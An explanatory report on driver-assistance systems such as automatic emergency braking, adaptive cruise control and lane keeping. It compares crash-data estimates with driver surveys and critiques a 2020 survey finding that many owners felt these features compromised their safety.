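# Perceived and Measured Safety of Driver-Assistance Systems: What Surveys Can and Cannot Show

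## What driver-assistance systems do and how their safety is expressed

Advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) warn the driver, briefly brake or steer the car, or continuously help with speed or steering while the driver stays responsible. Almost every new car in the United States now has at least one. Evidence about their safety comes from driver surveys and crash records, which at first sight disagree. In *Driver perceptions of advanced driver assistance systems and safety*, Le Page, Millar and colleagues surveyed US vehicle owners in June 2020, and about two in five of those with parking assist said that it compromised their safety most or every time they used it. Yet *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, an overview from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB),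 which brakes when a collision ahead seems imminent, have about half as many front-to-rear crashes as cars without it.

Both findings can be true because parking assist and automatic emergency braking (AEB) are different features, and the share of owners who feel unsafe is a different measure from the change in the number of crashes. Comparing drivers' opinions with crash data requires knowing which feature each number covers and what it counts.

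### Features that act only in danger

Crash-avoidance features activate only when their sensors detect danger. The definitions here follow *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) by PARTS, the partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. The AEB figure above also comes from PARTS.

Forward collision warning detects a possible collision with the vehicle ahead and alerts the driver, who must brake. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) gives the same warning and then brakes by itself to avoid the impact or make it less severe. Some versions also respond to pedestrians, or to crossing and turning traffic at intersections.

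What AEB can do depends on the hardware. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) describes BMW models from 2013–2017 on which the basic version of AEB used only radar and, on some models, worked only up to 35 mph. BMWs that also had adaptive cruise control combined radar with a camera, and their AEB worked across the full speed range even on the models where the basic version was limited. *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (Automotive Fleet, 2026) reports on four 2026 models that AAA, the American motoring organization, tested at simulated intersections. AEB prevented the collisions in the standardized scenarios, but three of the four cars crashed when another vehicle turned into their path.

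Lane departure warning tracks the car's position between the lane markings and alerts the driver when the car nears or crosses one. Lane keeping assistance, which Cicchino calls lane departure prevention, adds a brief steering input at that point, but the driver steers the rest of the time. On the 2017–2019 Nissan Rogue, both systems worked only at 37 mph and above.

### Features that work continuously

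Conventional cruise control holds a speed the driver chooses. It does not respond to anything outside the car, so the driver must brake for slower traffic. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) also senses the vehicle ahead and speeds up or slows down to keep a set gap. Some versions can follow traffic to a stop and start again. The driver still steers and must brake for whatever the system misses.

Lane centering steers continuously to hold the car near the middle of its lane. The name is easy to confuse with lane keeping, which a driver may feel a few times on a trip. Even researchers define lane keeping differently. PARTS treats it as a momentary correction, while Le Page and colleagues class it with systems that control steering continuously. A survey answer about "lane keeping" could therefore refer to either type of system.

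Partial automation combines ACC with lane centering, so the car controls both speed and steering. PARTS calls it active driving assistance, and carmakers sell it under names such as Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and General Motors' Super Cruise. Only some versions require hands on the wheel, but all require the driver to supervise constantly and take over when the system fails to handle something. Carmakers design it mainly for freeways and interstates.

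Parking assist differs from the other systems. As Le Page and colleagues describe it, the system parallel-parks the car while the driver watches with hands off the wheel. It controls the car continuously, but only at walking pace and for less than about a minute. People also use the name loosely for rear cameras and for sensors that beep near an obstacle, neither of which controls the car.

These two families would prevent crashes in different ways. AEB intervenes when a crash is already developing. The main theoretical case for ACC and partial automation is that constantly keeping a longer gap could stop the dangerous situation from arising. But Cicchino points out that partial automation uses sensors similar to those of the crash-avoidance features, with the same limitations, and that it can add a benefit only in crashes that AEB and lane keeping are not already preventing.

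The engineering body SAE International has a scale of driving automation that runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Only the first three levels concern a driver who is still driving:

- Level 0: the driver does all the sustained steering and speed control. Warnings and momentary interventions, AEB included, belong here.
- Level 1: the system continuously controls either steering or speed. ACC alone is Level 1, and so is lane centering alone.
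- Level 2: the system continuously controls both, and the driver supervises. This is partial automation. Le Page and colleagues also put hands-free parallel parking here.

The scale ranks systems by how much of the driving task they take on, not by how safe they are. AEB is at Level 0, the lowest level, but has some of the best evidence of any feature for reducing crashes. Conventional cruise control works continuously but is also Level 0 because it does not react to events on the road.

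### How many cars have them

PARTS published its latest market report in November 2026, covering about 139 million vehicles of model years 2015 to 2025. For model year 2025, forward collision warning and AEB were each on more than 99% of the vehicles in the data, and partial automation was on 50%, according to DataM Intelligence's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Market to Reach USD 229.00 Billion by 2035* (2026), a market-research firm's press release. Of the 24 features that PARTS tracked, 18 were on more than half. The partnership's 2024 report shows how quickly each feature arrived:

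| Feature | SAE level | Model year 2015 | Model year 2019 | Model year 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision warning | 0 | 12.8% | 57.8% | 94.0% |
| Automatic emergency braking | 0 | 4.0% | 56.3% | 94.0% |
| Lane departure warning | 0 | 12.6% | 62.1% | 92.5% |
| Lane keeping assistance | 0 | 1.4% | 49.6% | 86.3% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 1 | 4.7% | 46.4% | 68.2% |
| Lane centering | 1 | 0.8% | 18.1% | 53.9% |
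| Partial automation | 2 | 0.0% | 4.9% | 33.8% |

The figures for 2023 include only vehicles built by the end of July, and the 2024 report has no entry for parking assist or conventional cruise control.

These rates describe new cars, but the average passenger vehicle on US roads is 12.5 years old, according to the National Safety Council. The council cites a projection that about 51% of registered vehicles will have front crash prevention by 2027. A later council page gives a projection of 24% by 2029 for adaptive cruise control with lane centering.

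The other caution is that a car can count as having AEB and still fall short of the federal standard. For the 2024 report, manufacturers identified which vehicles met each definition, and PARTS set no performance test. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, reports that carmakers have kept a voluntary promise to put AEB on nearly all US vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. A 2024 federal rule requires considerably more, including braking for vehicles ahead at up to 90 mph. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed to delay that rule from September 2029 to September 2031. Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) quotes the agency's head as saying the technology had "not progressed as much as expected".

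### From crashes to a percentage

A count of crashes means little without the amount of driving behind it. Researchers call that amount exposure and usually count it in miles, though insurance studies often use the years for which a vehicle was insured. Three short formulas lead from there to the published figure:

crash rate = crashes ÷ exposure

rate ratio = crash rate with the feature ÷ crash rate without it

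percentage reduction = (1 − rate ratio) × 100

In an invented example, cars without automatic emergency braking (AEB) drive 10 million miles and hit the vehicle ahead 20 times, a rate of 2 crashes per million miles. Cars with AEB drive 12 million miles and hit the vehicle ahead 12 times, a rate of 1 per million. The rate ratio is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, a reduction of 50%. Comparing only the crash counts, 12 and 20, would give a reduction of 40%.

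The result applies only to the type of crash counted. Suppose the same cars also have 6 crashes of other kinds per million miles, which AEB does not affect. Their total crash rate then falls from 8 to 7 per million miles, a reduction of 12.5%. It would be correct to say either that AEB halves these cars' front-to-rear crashes or that it cuts their total crashes by an eighth.

Crash rates also depend on where the miles are driven. In 2021, interstates carried 26% of all miles driven in the United States but had only 10% of the crashes, a comparison Cicchino uses to show why analyses have to account for road type. Those shares imply that the crash rate per mile on interstates was about 0.32 times the rate on other roads. If a system had no effect and drivers used it only on interstates, comparing miles with the system on against miles on all other roads would therefore show an apparent 68%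 reduction in the crash rate. A fair comparison needs the same kind of driving in both groups.

### Equipped, switched on, acting

"The effect of the feature" can mean the effect of a car having the feature, of the feature being switched on, or of the feature acting at a particular moment.

Most crash studies estimate the effect of equipping a car with a feature. Researchers can use a vehicle's identification number to look up what the factory installed, but not how the driver used it. Cicchino, for example, knew which of the Nissans and BMWs in the study had partial automation, but not how often their drivers used it or whether it was on at the time of a crash. An estimate for equipped cars therefore averages over drivers who use a feature constantly and drivers who turned it off. That average is the useful number for a regulator deciding whether to require automatic emergency braking, because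 a rule can put the feature in every car without making every driver keep it on.

For a feature that drivers have to switch on, the two effects can differ greatly. Suppose partial automation halved the crash rate while it was on, and drivers used it for a tenth of their miles. If those miles were as risky as the rest, equipped cars would have only 5% fewer crashes overall. If those miles were all on interstates and the rest were all on other roads, the reduction would be less than 2%, based on the 2021 shares. A study of equipped cars that counted crashes on every road could easily miss an effect of that size, whether it was a benefit or a harm.

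The third effect concerns the seconds when a feature intervenes. AEB may be on for every mile of a year's driving and brake hard only once or twice. A track test such as AAA's isolates those moments and shows whether the car stops in a given situation, but not how often drivers meet that situation or whether they would have braked in time themselves. ACC and lane centering act nearly the whole time they are on, adjusting speed or steering.

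### Perceived and measured safety

Perceived safety is how safe or unsafe a driver says a feature is or feels. Measured safety is the estimated change in crashes or injuries that a feature causes, relative to driving without it. Crashes that automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents leave no police reports, so researchers estimate its effect by comparing cars with and without it. The two groups of cars may also differ in age, other equipment and who drives them, so NHTSA writes that AEB "was associated with" fewer crashes. Concluding that AEB caused the reduction also requires arguing that the two groups were otherwise alike.

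Perceived safety has no built-in comparison of this kind. An owner who feels that parking assist compromises safety might mean that it is worse than parking by hand, that it once came too close to a pillar, or that sitting with hands off a turning wheel is unpleasant. The owner is also judging the feature in use, whereas the AEB figure covers cars equipped with AEB, regardless of how their drivers use it. To compare the two directly, a researcher would need crash data for parking with and without parking assist. Exposure would be better measured in parking maneuvers than in miles.

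## The 2020 survey in which drivers said assistance compromises their safety

The parking-assist figure comes from the second of two surveys by a mostly Canadian group of researchers in engineering and social science. *Drivers' Awareness, Knowledge, and Use of Autonomous Driving Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (Bronson, Le Page and colleagues, 2019) reported the first, in which 1,008 Americans answered 26 questions. In June 2020 the group surveyed another 1,018 US vehicle owners online and asked about individual features. Le Page and colleagues posted the new paper as a revised version of the old one, so its preprint number dates from 2019, although the answers are from 2020 and the reference list has entries retrieved in September 2021.

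Le Page and colleagues believe their survey was the first of its kind, and they acknowledge that they did not design it to focus solely on perceived safety. Open Roboethics Institute's *Public Opinion Surveys on Self-Driving Cars* describes the survey series as joint work with the Korea Transport Institute on autonomy, privacy and training, meant to support South Korean policy on self-driving cars.

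### Who answered, and how

Both surveys ran on SurveyMonkey, a commercial survey platform. For the 2019 survey, the group used the company's Contribute panel and balanced the sample by age and gender to match the census. SurveyMonkey describes Contribute as an opt-in panel that it recruits from people who already take surveys on its site. Panelists volunteer, and SurveyMonkey gives 50 cents per survey to a charity they choose.

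In the 2020 survey, owners of a feature reported how often they used it and how often they felt it compromised their safety. The two questions had nearly identical answer scales, from "never" to "every time". The published percentages combine the top two answers, "most of the time" and "every time".

Respondents answered the same questions about conventional cruise control, so the other percentages can be compared with those for an old, familiar technology. If people just like to complain about car technology, or tend to choose high ratings on any scale, some of that should show up in the cruise-control answers too.

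### What the owners answered

| Feature | Owners who felt it compromised their safety most or every time | Gap from cruise control | Multiple of the cruise-control share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking assist | 40.7% | 24.2 points | 2.5 |
| Lane keeping | 37.0% | 20.5 points | 2.2 |
| Adaptive cruise control (ACC) | 30.4% | 13.9 points | 1.8 |
| Conventional cruise control | 16.5% | – | 1 |

Le Page and colleagues summarize this as "at least 40%" of drivers feeling that driver assistance often compromises their safety, but the table's 40.7% is the highest of the four figures and describes parking assist alone. About 209 respondents said they had parking assist, so 40.7% is about 85 people, or 8% of the sample. "Up to 41% of a feature's owners" would be accurate. Estimating the share of all drivers would require counting how many people felt this way about at least one of their features.

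With 209 owners, chance alone can move the result by several points. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.407 × 0.593 ÷ 209) ≈ 0.067

or about 7 percentage points either way, a range of roughly 34% to 47%. The lane-keeping figure falls inside that range, so the survey does not establish that parking assist feels less safe than lane keeping. The gap from cruise control is a different matter. Even if the cruise-control group had been as small as the parking-assist group, a gap of 24 points would be more than five times its standard error. Something other than luck produced it.

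The 7-point figure also assumes a random sample, which this survey did not use. SurveyMonkey does not report margins of error for its own research surveys because, it says, only probability-based designs can have one. People who volunteer for online surveys may differ from other drivers in ways that a larger sample would not correct.

The 2019 survey is a useful check on the 2020 results because mostly the same researchers asked similar questions of a similar number of Americans. Only 11% of respondents said they had ever felt that the systems they used compromised their safety. That question covered every system a person had used and any single occasion, so more people should have said yes to it than to a question about whether one feature compromised their safety on most occasions. Yet the lowest figure from 2020, for ordinary cruise control, is 16.5%. Reported use also differed: in 2019,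 67% said they never or rarely used optional features such as ACC, whereas in 2020 about 71% of owners of lane-keeping systems said they used them most or all of the time.

Cars did not change enough in a year to explain the difference between the two surveys, but the questions changed from a yes-or-no question about assistance in general to a frequency scale for each feature. Part of the difference may also come from who answered and which systems they had in mind. Because the result varied so much between two surveys by the same group, it is a poor basis for a precise percentage.

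### What people thought they were rating

Le Page and colleagues did not describe the features to respondents, to avoid influencing people's understanding of what was in their cars. That was reasonable for measuring awareness, but it weakens the survey as a measure of safety because people use names like "parking assist" loosely.

The group had seen an earlier result change when it left out a definition. Its 2017 and 2018 surveys defined "autonomous car", and 11% of respondents said they had never heard of one. The 2019 survey dropped the definition, and the share rose to 21%. Bronson and colleagues thought the increase was probably due to the wording.

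Evidence from outside the survey suggests that most of the 209 parking-assist owners had only beeping sensors. In the 2019 survey, 3.5% of men and 1.6% of women who knew of assistance features in their cars reported automatic parking. In the 2020 survey, about 20% of the sample reported "parking assist". Self-parking cars cannot have spread that fast, but sensors were already common. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a nonprofit that analyzes insurance data, estimated that 27% of registered US vehicles had rear parking sensors in 2019 (*Predicted availability and prevalence of safety features on registered vehicles*, 2020) and 41% in 2021 (*Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles*, 2022).

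The term "lane keeping" has the same problem. By the institute's 2021 estimates, about 20% of registered vehicles had lane departure warning, with or without a steering correction, but only 3% had ACC with lane centering. An owner who answered about lane keeping was therefore much more likely to have a car that gave warnings or brief steering corrections than one that steered continuously.

Le Page and colleagues suggest that respondents may have counted lower-level warnings and sensors as lane keeping or parking assist, which would explain why reported use was higher than in earlier surveys. The same confusion could also affect their safety result. If many of the 85 people were thinking of a warning beep, we can learn little from the 40.7% about how it feels when a car takes over the steering, and the ranking of "higher-level" features below cruise control loses much of its meaning.

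A simpler reason to doubt the ACC figure is that 35.8% of respondents, roughly 365 people, did not know whether they had it. The share who did have it was probably much lower. Vehicle makers in PARTS, which represent about 80% of the market, built about 19.7 million vehicles with ACC for model years 2015 to 2020, so the whole industry may have built around 25 million. Experian, a data company, counted 281.4 million light vehicles on US roads at the end of 2020, which puts ACC on about 9% of them. This estimate is rough because it leaves out older cars with ACC and counts some that had been scrapped. At that rate, a random sample of 1,018 owners would include about 90 people with ACC. With a group that small, the ACC figure would change considerably if a few dozen people mistook ordinary cruise control for ACC.

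Another 2.4% of the sample, about 24 people, said they had never driven. These answers may not all be false, since a person can own a car without driving it, but they mean that screening for vehicle owners did not exclude people with no driving experience to report.

### Several answers from one person

Le Page and colleagues used a multivariate analysis of variance, which compares groups on more than one outcome at once, to test whether the features differed in frequency of use and perceived safety. The method treats every answer as coming from a different person, but in this survey an owner of both lane keeping and parking assist answered about each of them.

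The analysis treated its 1,583 answers as independent, which left 1,575 error degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information a test has. Only 1,018 people responded, so at least 565 of the answers came from someone who had already answered about another feature. An anxious driver may rate every feature as unsafe, and the analysis would count that driver several times.

This makes the published significance levels unreliable, though they don't necessarily overstate the evidence. When the same person rates two features, general anxiety raises both ratings and partly cancels out of the difference between them. A paired analysis, which compares each person's own ratings, could therefore find stronger evidence of a difference than the published test did. It would also be more informative, because it would show whether people who own both cruise control and lane keeping feel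 less safe with lane keeping, or whether the difference only reflects who owns each feature.

The paper also has smaller numerical errors. The ownership percentages fit a base of about 1,029 people rather than 1,018, which makes little difference. The paper gives Pillai's trace, a measure of effect size, as 0.12, but the F statistic printed with it corresponds to about 0.012. The decimal point is probably misplaced, which makes the effect look ten times as large as it was. With more than 1,500 answers, even a small effect can be statistically significant.

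### Heavy use and frequent danger

Oddly, heavier use went with more frequent feelings of danger. Owners used lane keeping more than the other features, yet 37.0% of them felt that it compromised their safety most or every time they used it. About 71% were regular users, and because the two percentages add up to 108%, at least 8% of lane-keeping owners must be in both groups. The overlap could be as high as 37%, and would be about 26% if the two answers were unrelated. Why would so many owners regularly use a feature that they feel endangers them most of the time?

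Drivers may be right about the danger and still leave the feature on. A steering correction at the wrong moment is unpleasant and may be hazardous, but a driver might put up with it because the feature helps at other times. "Most of the time" is a strong claim, however. Crashes are far too rare to explain these answers, so the owners must mean something milder and more frequent, such as an unexpected pull on the wheel, a distracting alarm or general unease about sharing control.

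Le Page and colleagues point to default settings. If lane keeping switches on with the engine, a driver "uses" it on every trip without choosing to, so high use doesn't show approval. This explanation is plausible and resolves much of the paradox. It would fit parking sensors, but it works less well for a self-parking system, which the driver has to start each time. It also explains only the high use, since default settings don't by themselves make anyone feel unsafe.

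Misreading could explain why a driver would report using lane keeping "every time" and also say that it compromises their safety "every time". The safety question comes just after the usage question and has almost the same scale. A hurried reader could take it as asking how often the feature is involved in their safety and tick "every time" again, meaning the opposite of what the researchers recorded. The word "compromise" makes this mistake easier because the reader has to notice that the high end of the scale is now the bad end. Asking a few dozen owners to explain their answers aloud would quickly show whether people misread the question this way.

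Some respondents do not read the questions at all. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020) found that insincere respondents in opt-in polls tend to approve of everything. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested 11,114 opt-in respondents with questions whose true answer was almost certainly no. Of these respondents, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% said yes to at least one of four such questions. Before any screening, 7% of the sample answered yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary yes-or-no questions.

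People like this distort the figures for rare features most, because they make up a larger share of the reported owners. Suppose that 72 respondents, 7% of the 2020 sample, claimed every feature and always chose one of the top two answers. Suppose also that 900 respondents reported having cruise control, and that about 9% of sincere owners felt endangered by each of cruise control and parking assist. The 72 would be 8% of the reported cruise-control owners but 34% of the reported parking-assist owners. The survey would then show 16.5% for cruise control and about 40.5% for parking assist, almost exactly what Le Page and colleagues found, even though the example assumes no real difference between the features.

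That example is invented and rather extreme. Mercer's respondents came from a different source, and bogus respondents mostly want rewards, of which Contribute offers few. SurveyMonkey's *Putting our Audience survey panel quality to the test* reports on three survey waves from December 2015 to February 2016, in which 97% of panelists varied their answers within a grid and 94% passed a trap question. The company was assessing its own product, and Mercer notes that checks for repeated answers miss most bogus respondents. Still, these results make 7% look high for this panel. The example does show that cruise control is a weaker baseline than it seems, because the comparison would cancel out careless answers only if careless people were equally common among the owners of each feature.

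The page *ORI-KOTI 2020 public opinion poll data*, from the Open Roboethics Institute, links to the questionnaire, the SurveyMonkey report and the data files. An analyst with the individual answers could count the people who gave matching replies on use and safety, check whether the 85 unhappy parking-assist owners also claimed every other feature, and recalculate the percentages without them. The gap between parking assist and cruise control would be much more convincing if it remained among people who own both features and answered the rest of the survey sensibly.

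### From feeling unsafe to being unsafe

Le Page and colleagues call it "alarming" that so many licensed drivers feel this way, and say the finding "strongly suggests ADAS does not straightforwardly improve safety". They prefer their result to those of earlier surveys, which did not establish how much respondents had used the features. Asking owners about their own experience is an improvement, but a smaller one when over a third of the sample cannot say whether they have ACC.

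Drivers' feelings about these systems do not show how the systems affect safety, because the survey recorded no crashes and did not compare assisted with unassisted driving. The four percentages also do not cover automatic emergency braking (AEB), so they cannot support a conclusion about driver assistance as a whole. The claim is easier to defend on a weaker reading of "straightforwardly", because a feature that startles drivers or that they switch off may improve safety less than its designers expected. The survey is some evidence that this could be happening.

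The authors also suggest that a lack of training may make drivers feel unsafe. In the 2020 survey, 30.1% had little or no knowledge of the systems, 33.4% had received instruction from a dealership, and 7.7% had taken a driving course that covered them. Most had learned by using the features on the road. These figures are good reasons to worry about training, but they do not show that it affected the safety answers. Testing that would require comparing trained and untrained owners of the same feature. The 2019 results do not clearly support the suggestion either, since women reported better training than men, but more of them felt unsafe.

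Le Page and colleagues want carmakers to be required to publish clear information about the limits of their systems, and want driver training and licensing to cover the supervision of assistance features. The finding that people do not know what their cars do can justify both proposals, and it is much better supported than the 40% figure. The claim that the industry's move toward more complex systems is "unsustainable" needs more support, because it depends on the ranking of higher-level features below cruise control, and therefore on respondents having had those features in mind.

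The researchers' most cautious conclusion, and their soundest, is that the answers show "at the very least" an urgent need for naturalistic driving studies, which record ordinary trips with cameras and sensors. Such recordings could show what the car, the driver and the surrounding traffic were doing when an owner felt that a feature had compromised safety. They would be worth collecting even if the true share of uneasy owners were 10% rather than 40%, because the survey does not establish whether the unease comes from a real hazard.

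## How different survey questions measure different things

In a survey by Le Page and colleagues, about 30% of adaptive cruise control (ACC) owners felt that it compromised their safety most or all of the times they used it. Yet 78% of ACC owners in an earlier American survey for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety said they trusted it for highway driving (McDonald, Carney and McGehee, 2018, *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*).

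Part of the gap probably comes from who answered. McDonald and colleagues wrote to registered owners of 2016 and 2017 models that had at least three assistance features as standard, and described each feature in the questionnaire. About 13% replied, and their median age was 59. The two sets of owners also answered different questions, and a driver can trust a system overall while still remembering many times when it was worrying.

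Survey questions about driver assistance ask people to judge a risk, report a feeling, recall an event, or work out what would have happened without the feature.

### What the respondent has to do

A stated-risk question asks people to judge a risk, which they can do without having used the product. In a survey across 31 countries, the polling company Ipsos (2026) found that 36% of people would feel safe in a self-driving car and 36% would not, though most of them cannot have ridden in one. Such answers are good evidence of what people believe, and so of what they might buy or want a government to ban. But respondents picture different products and compare them with different things, perhaps their own driving or a taxi driver's.

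The other three tasks depend on experience. McDonald and colleagues measured feelings by asking owners how far they agreed with statements such as "I trust the technology" and "I think the technology makes me feel safer". Only someone who has used a feature can report such feelings. The answers are good evidence of what the feature is like to use but weaker evidence of danger, because people react to what they notice. Drivers easily notice an abrupt tug on the wheel, even if it is harmless, but may not notice that a camera cannot detect lane markings in low sun until they need it to.

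Survey answers also depend on whether the questions are about harm or benefit. Le Page and colleagues asked owners to rate how often a feature compromised safety, from "never" to "every time". An owner who felt much safer with ACC could only answer "never", the same answer as an owner who felt no difference.

Questions about events call for more definite answers. McDonald and colleagues asked owners whether their ACC had ever behaved in a way that confused them, and 14% said yes. In *System Limitation Experiences by Swedish Drivers Using ACC and LKA*, Klingegård and Larsson used a 2021 survey of 1,822 drivers to study which limits of ACC and lane keeping assistance people had encountered. One reliable account is enough to show that a fault can happen, but estimating how often it happens also requires knowing how far the person drove with the feature on, which few people could say. Drivers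 also forget events, misdate them and blame the wrong system.

Survey questions are hardest to answer when they ask what would have happened without the system. Consumer Reports' *Positive Impact of Advanced Safety Systems for Cars* describes the owner of a 2014 Outback whose automatic emergency braking (AEB) slowed the car when another driver cut across its path. "I feel without a doubt there would have been an accident," the owner said. The owner saw the other car and felt the brakes, but could only predict how they would have reacted without AEB. That prediction can be wrong even when the owner's memory of the event is perfect.

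### Four true answers from one driver

Ruth, a hypothetical driver, has made 200 trips with adaptive cruise control (ACC) on. On 120 of them, the car approached slower traffic faster than she liked, and for a second or two she felt that it was putting her in danger. She has never crashed or had to brake hard or swerve with ACC on. Once, after reading a road sign, she looked back at the road and found the car already slowing for stopped traffic. She also thinks that many people drive too close to the car in front and that ACC would keep them further back.

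| Question | Ruth's answer | What she bases it on |
|---|---|---|
| How risky is ACC for drivers in general? | Not very | Her opinion of how other people drive |
| How often have you felt that ACC compromised your safety? | Most of the time | 120 of her 200 trips |
| Have you had a crash or near-crash with ACC on? | Never | All 200 trips |
| Has ACC ever helped you avoid a crash? | Yes | The one trip with the stopped traffic |

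Ruth answered all four questions truthfully, yet a newspaper could use her answers to report that drivers think ACC is safe, that it frightens them, that it causes them no trouble, or that it saves them from crashes. She could have given the same answers whether ACC had raised or lowered her chance of a crash by a fifth.

### Imagined risk and felt risk

Le Page and colleagues cite two European studies as evidence that drivers elsewhere also feel unsafe with assistance systems, but neither study supports that claim very well.

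*sCARy! Risk Perceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Brell, Philipsen and Ziefle, 2019) compared how risky people consider conventional driving and connected and autonomous driving. Focus groups with 17 people identified which risks mattered, and 516 Germans then filled in a questionnaire rating the risks to data, the traffic environment, the vehicle and its passengers. They saw less risk in conventional driving than in the newer kinds. This German study has been described as finding that people see more risk in cars with adaptive cruise control (ACC) than in cars without it, and less once they have used it, although it compared conventional driving with connected and autonomous driving.

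Brell and colleagues considered driver assistance only as part of respondents' backgrounds. They sorted respondents into three groups by their experience with assistance functions, and those with more experience saw less risk in the new technologies. The study therefore measured stated risk for cars that hardly any respondents could have used.

Experience with the features may have reduced people's fears, or people with fewer fears may have been more willing to buy and use the features. The first explanation is slightly better supported, because experience made no difference to how risky people thought the handling of their data was. General enthusiasm for technology should have reduced that worry too, whereas driving with ACC doesn't teach people where the car sends its data. Only a study of the same people before and after they started using the features could show which explanation is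 right. Even then, drivers might have grown calmer either because the system works well or because it has not failed yet.

*Availability, Demand, Perceived Constraints and Disuse of ADAS Technologies in Spain* (Lijarcio, Useche and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 1,207 drivers about 28 features, after they were given a written description of each. Drivers who had a feature but did not use it gave a reason. The main reason was distrust for lane keeping assistance (34.2% of answers) and distraction for automatic parking (33.3%). Le Page and colleagues swap the two features, so their paper gives the 34.2% as distrust of automatic parking.

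The lane-keeping figure comes from very few people. Only 7.1% of the drivers, about 86, had the feature, and no feature in the study had a non-use rate above 65.4%, so at most 56 people could have given a reason for not using lane keeping. The 34.2% who mentioned distrust must be 13 of 38 people, because no other group of 56 or fewer produces that percentage. Those 13 are about 15% of the drivers who had lane keeping and 1% of everyone in the survey. Some of them may never have tried it, in which case their distrust is closer to a stated-risk answer than to a report of experience.

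Lijarcio and colleagues also asked drivers how useful each feature was, and the average scores ranged from 7.5 to 8.9 out of 10. A reader who saw only the reasons for not using the features would think that drivers as a whole viewed them much more negatively than they did.

### Are users' answers more accurate?

Le Page and colleagues think that asking about direct experience gives "a more accurate read on the perceived safety of a system". The claim is only about perceived safety, and it has some merit, because someone who has felt a car steer itself knows more about how that feels than someone who has only read about it.

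However, their survey did not fully exclude guesses by non-users. Of the 293 respondents who reported having ACC, 11.3% (about 33 people) said they never activated it, which leaves 260 users. Yet the statistical analysis includes 279 people who rated both their use of ACC and how often it compromised their safety. So at least 19 people rated how often ACC compromised their safety even though they said they never used it. For conventional cruise control, the same calculation gives at least 53. Some may have tried the feature once and given it up. Others may have ticked "never" for both questions, which would lower the published percentages. McDonald and colleagues also found that about 11% of owners never used their ACC, but did not ask those owners about their patterns of use.

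Excluding non-users is also a problem because people who dislike a feature tend to stop using it. In *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025) interviewed drivers of partially automated cars and found that trust and the sense of control influenced whether drivers avoided the systems or switched them off.

Suppose that 100 people own a feature and 40 of them feel unsafe with it. Of those 40, 30 stop using it. Of the 60 who feel safe, 6 stop because they don't need it. Even if nobody changes their mind or answers carelessly, the share who report feeling unsafe depends on who is surveyed. It would be 16% (10 of 64) among current users and 83% (30 of 36) among people who have stopped. A survey of everyone who has ever used the feature would give the correct figure of 40%.

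The selection bias is smaller for a feature that turns on automatically when the car starts, since many drivers leave it on even if they dislike it. Selection also begins before anyone drives the car, because people who distrust adaptive cruise control (ACC) may not pay for it, and a survey of owners leaves them out.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by lending people cars. Automotive Fleet describes an evaluation in which drivers used several models for between one day and three weeks with the assistance features always on, so nobody could drop out by switching one off. The drivers' opinions depended heavily on the car. They rated ACC above active lane keeping in the Audi A4 and Q7 but preferred lane keeping in the Honda Civic. A national percentage for how safe "lane keeping" feels averages over systems that drivers experience differently. Even three weeks, though, may be too short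 for first impressions to wear off. In the survey by McDonald and colleagues, 83% of ACC owners said they understood it better after driving with it for a while.

So asking people about their own experience improves a survey of perceived safety if it includes former users and describes the feature clearly.

### Satisfied owners

Surveys of owners often give favorable results. *Toyota drivers' experiences with Dynamic Radar Cruise Control* (Eichelberger and McCartt, 2016) reports on telephone interviews in the summer of 2013 with 183 owners of Toyota Sienna and Prius models that had ACC and front crash prevention. About nine in ten wanted each of these on their next vehicle. For lane departure warning and prevention, which only the Prius had, the figure was 71%.

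Whether drivers would want a feature again depends on their overall opinion of it, which covers comfort, usefulness and annoyance as well as safety. They can want it again even if they drive worse with it, and some may like it because it lets them watch the road less. Le Page and colleagues report from the same study that 11% of drivers who used ACC usually waited for the warning before braking as they approached another vehicle, and that 4% of those with ACC looked away from the road more often when using it.

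Drivers can also trust a system because they overestimate what it can do. In the survey by McDonald and colleagues, 24% of ACC owners thought the system could brake successfully in any situation once it had detected a vehicle ahead. If some of the 78% who trusted ACC on highways held this belief, better information should make them trust it less. Their driving might then improve even as the percentage reporting trust fell.

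### Crashes that did not happen

The most impressive favorable result comes from a 2019 survey by Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organization, which covered about 72,000 vehicles. CBS News reported that about 57% of respondents said features such as AEB, blind spot warning and lane keeping assistance had helped prevent collisions. The Truth About Cars' *Survey Suggests Most Motorists Dig Advanced Driving Aids* gives the results for individual features. Consumer Reports' *Most Drivers Like New Advanced Safety Technology, CR Survey Says* describes a later survey that asked over 47,000 members how satisfied they were.

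| Feature | Said it had helped avoid a crash, 2019 | Overall satisfaction, later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Blind spot warning | 60% | 64% |
| Rear cross traffic warning | 52% | 72% |
| Forward collision warning or AEB | 47% | 56% for the warning, 59% for AEB |
| Adaptive cruise control (ACC) | 19% | 63% |

Owners credit ACC with avoiding crashes far less than they credit the other features, but they like it slightly more than AEB. Consumer Reports explained the low figure by calling ACC a convenience feature. Asking about avoided crashes may also favor features that intervene at the last moment. A driver can report that AEB braked hard behind a stopped truck, but if ACC prevents a crash by keeping a longer gap, no emergency develops and the driver has nothing to report.

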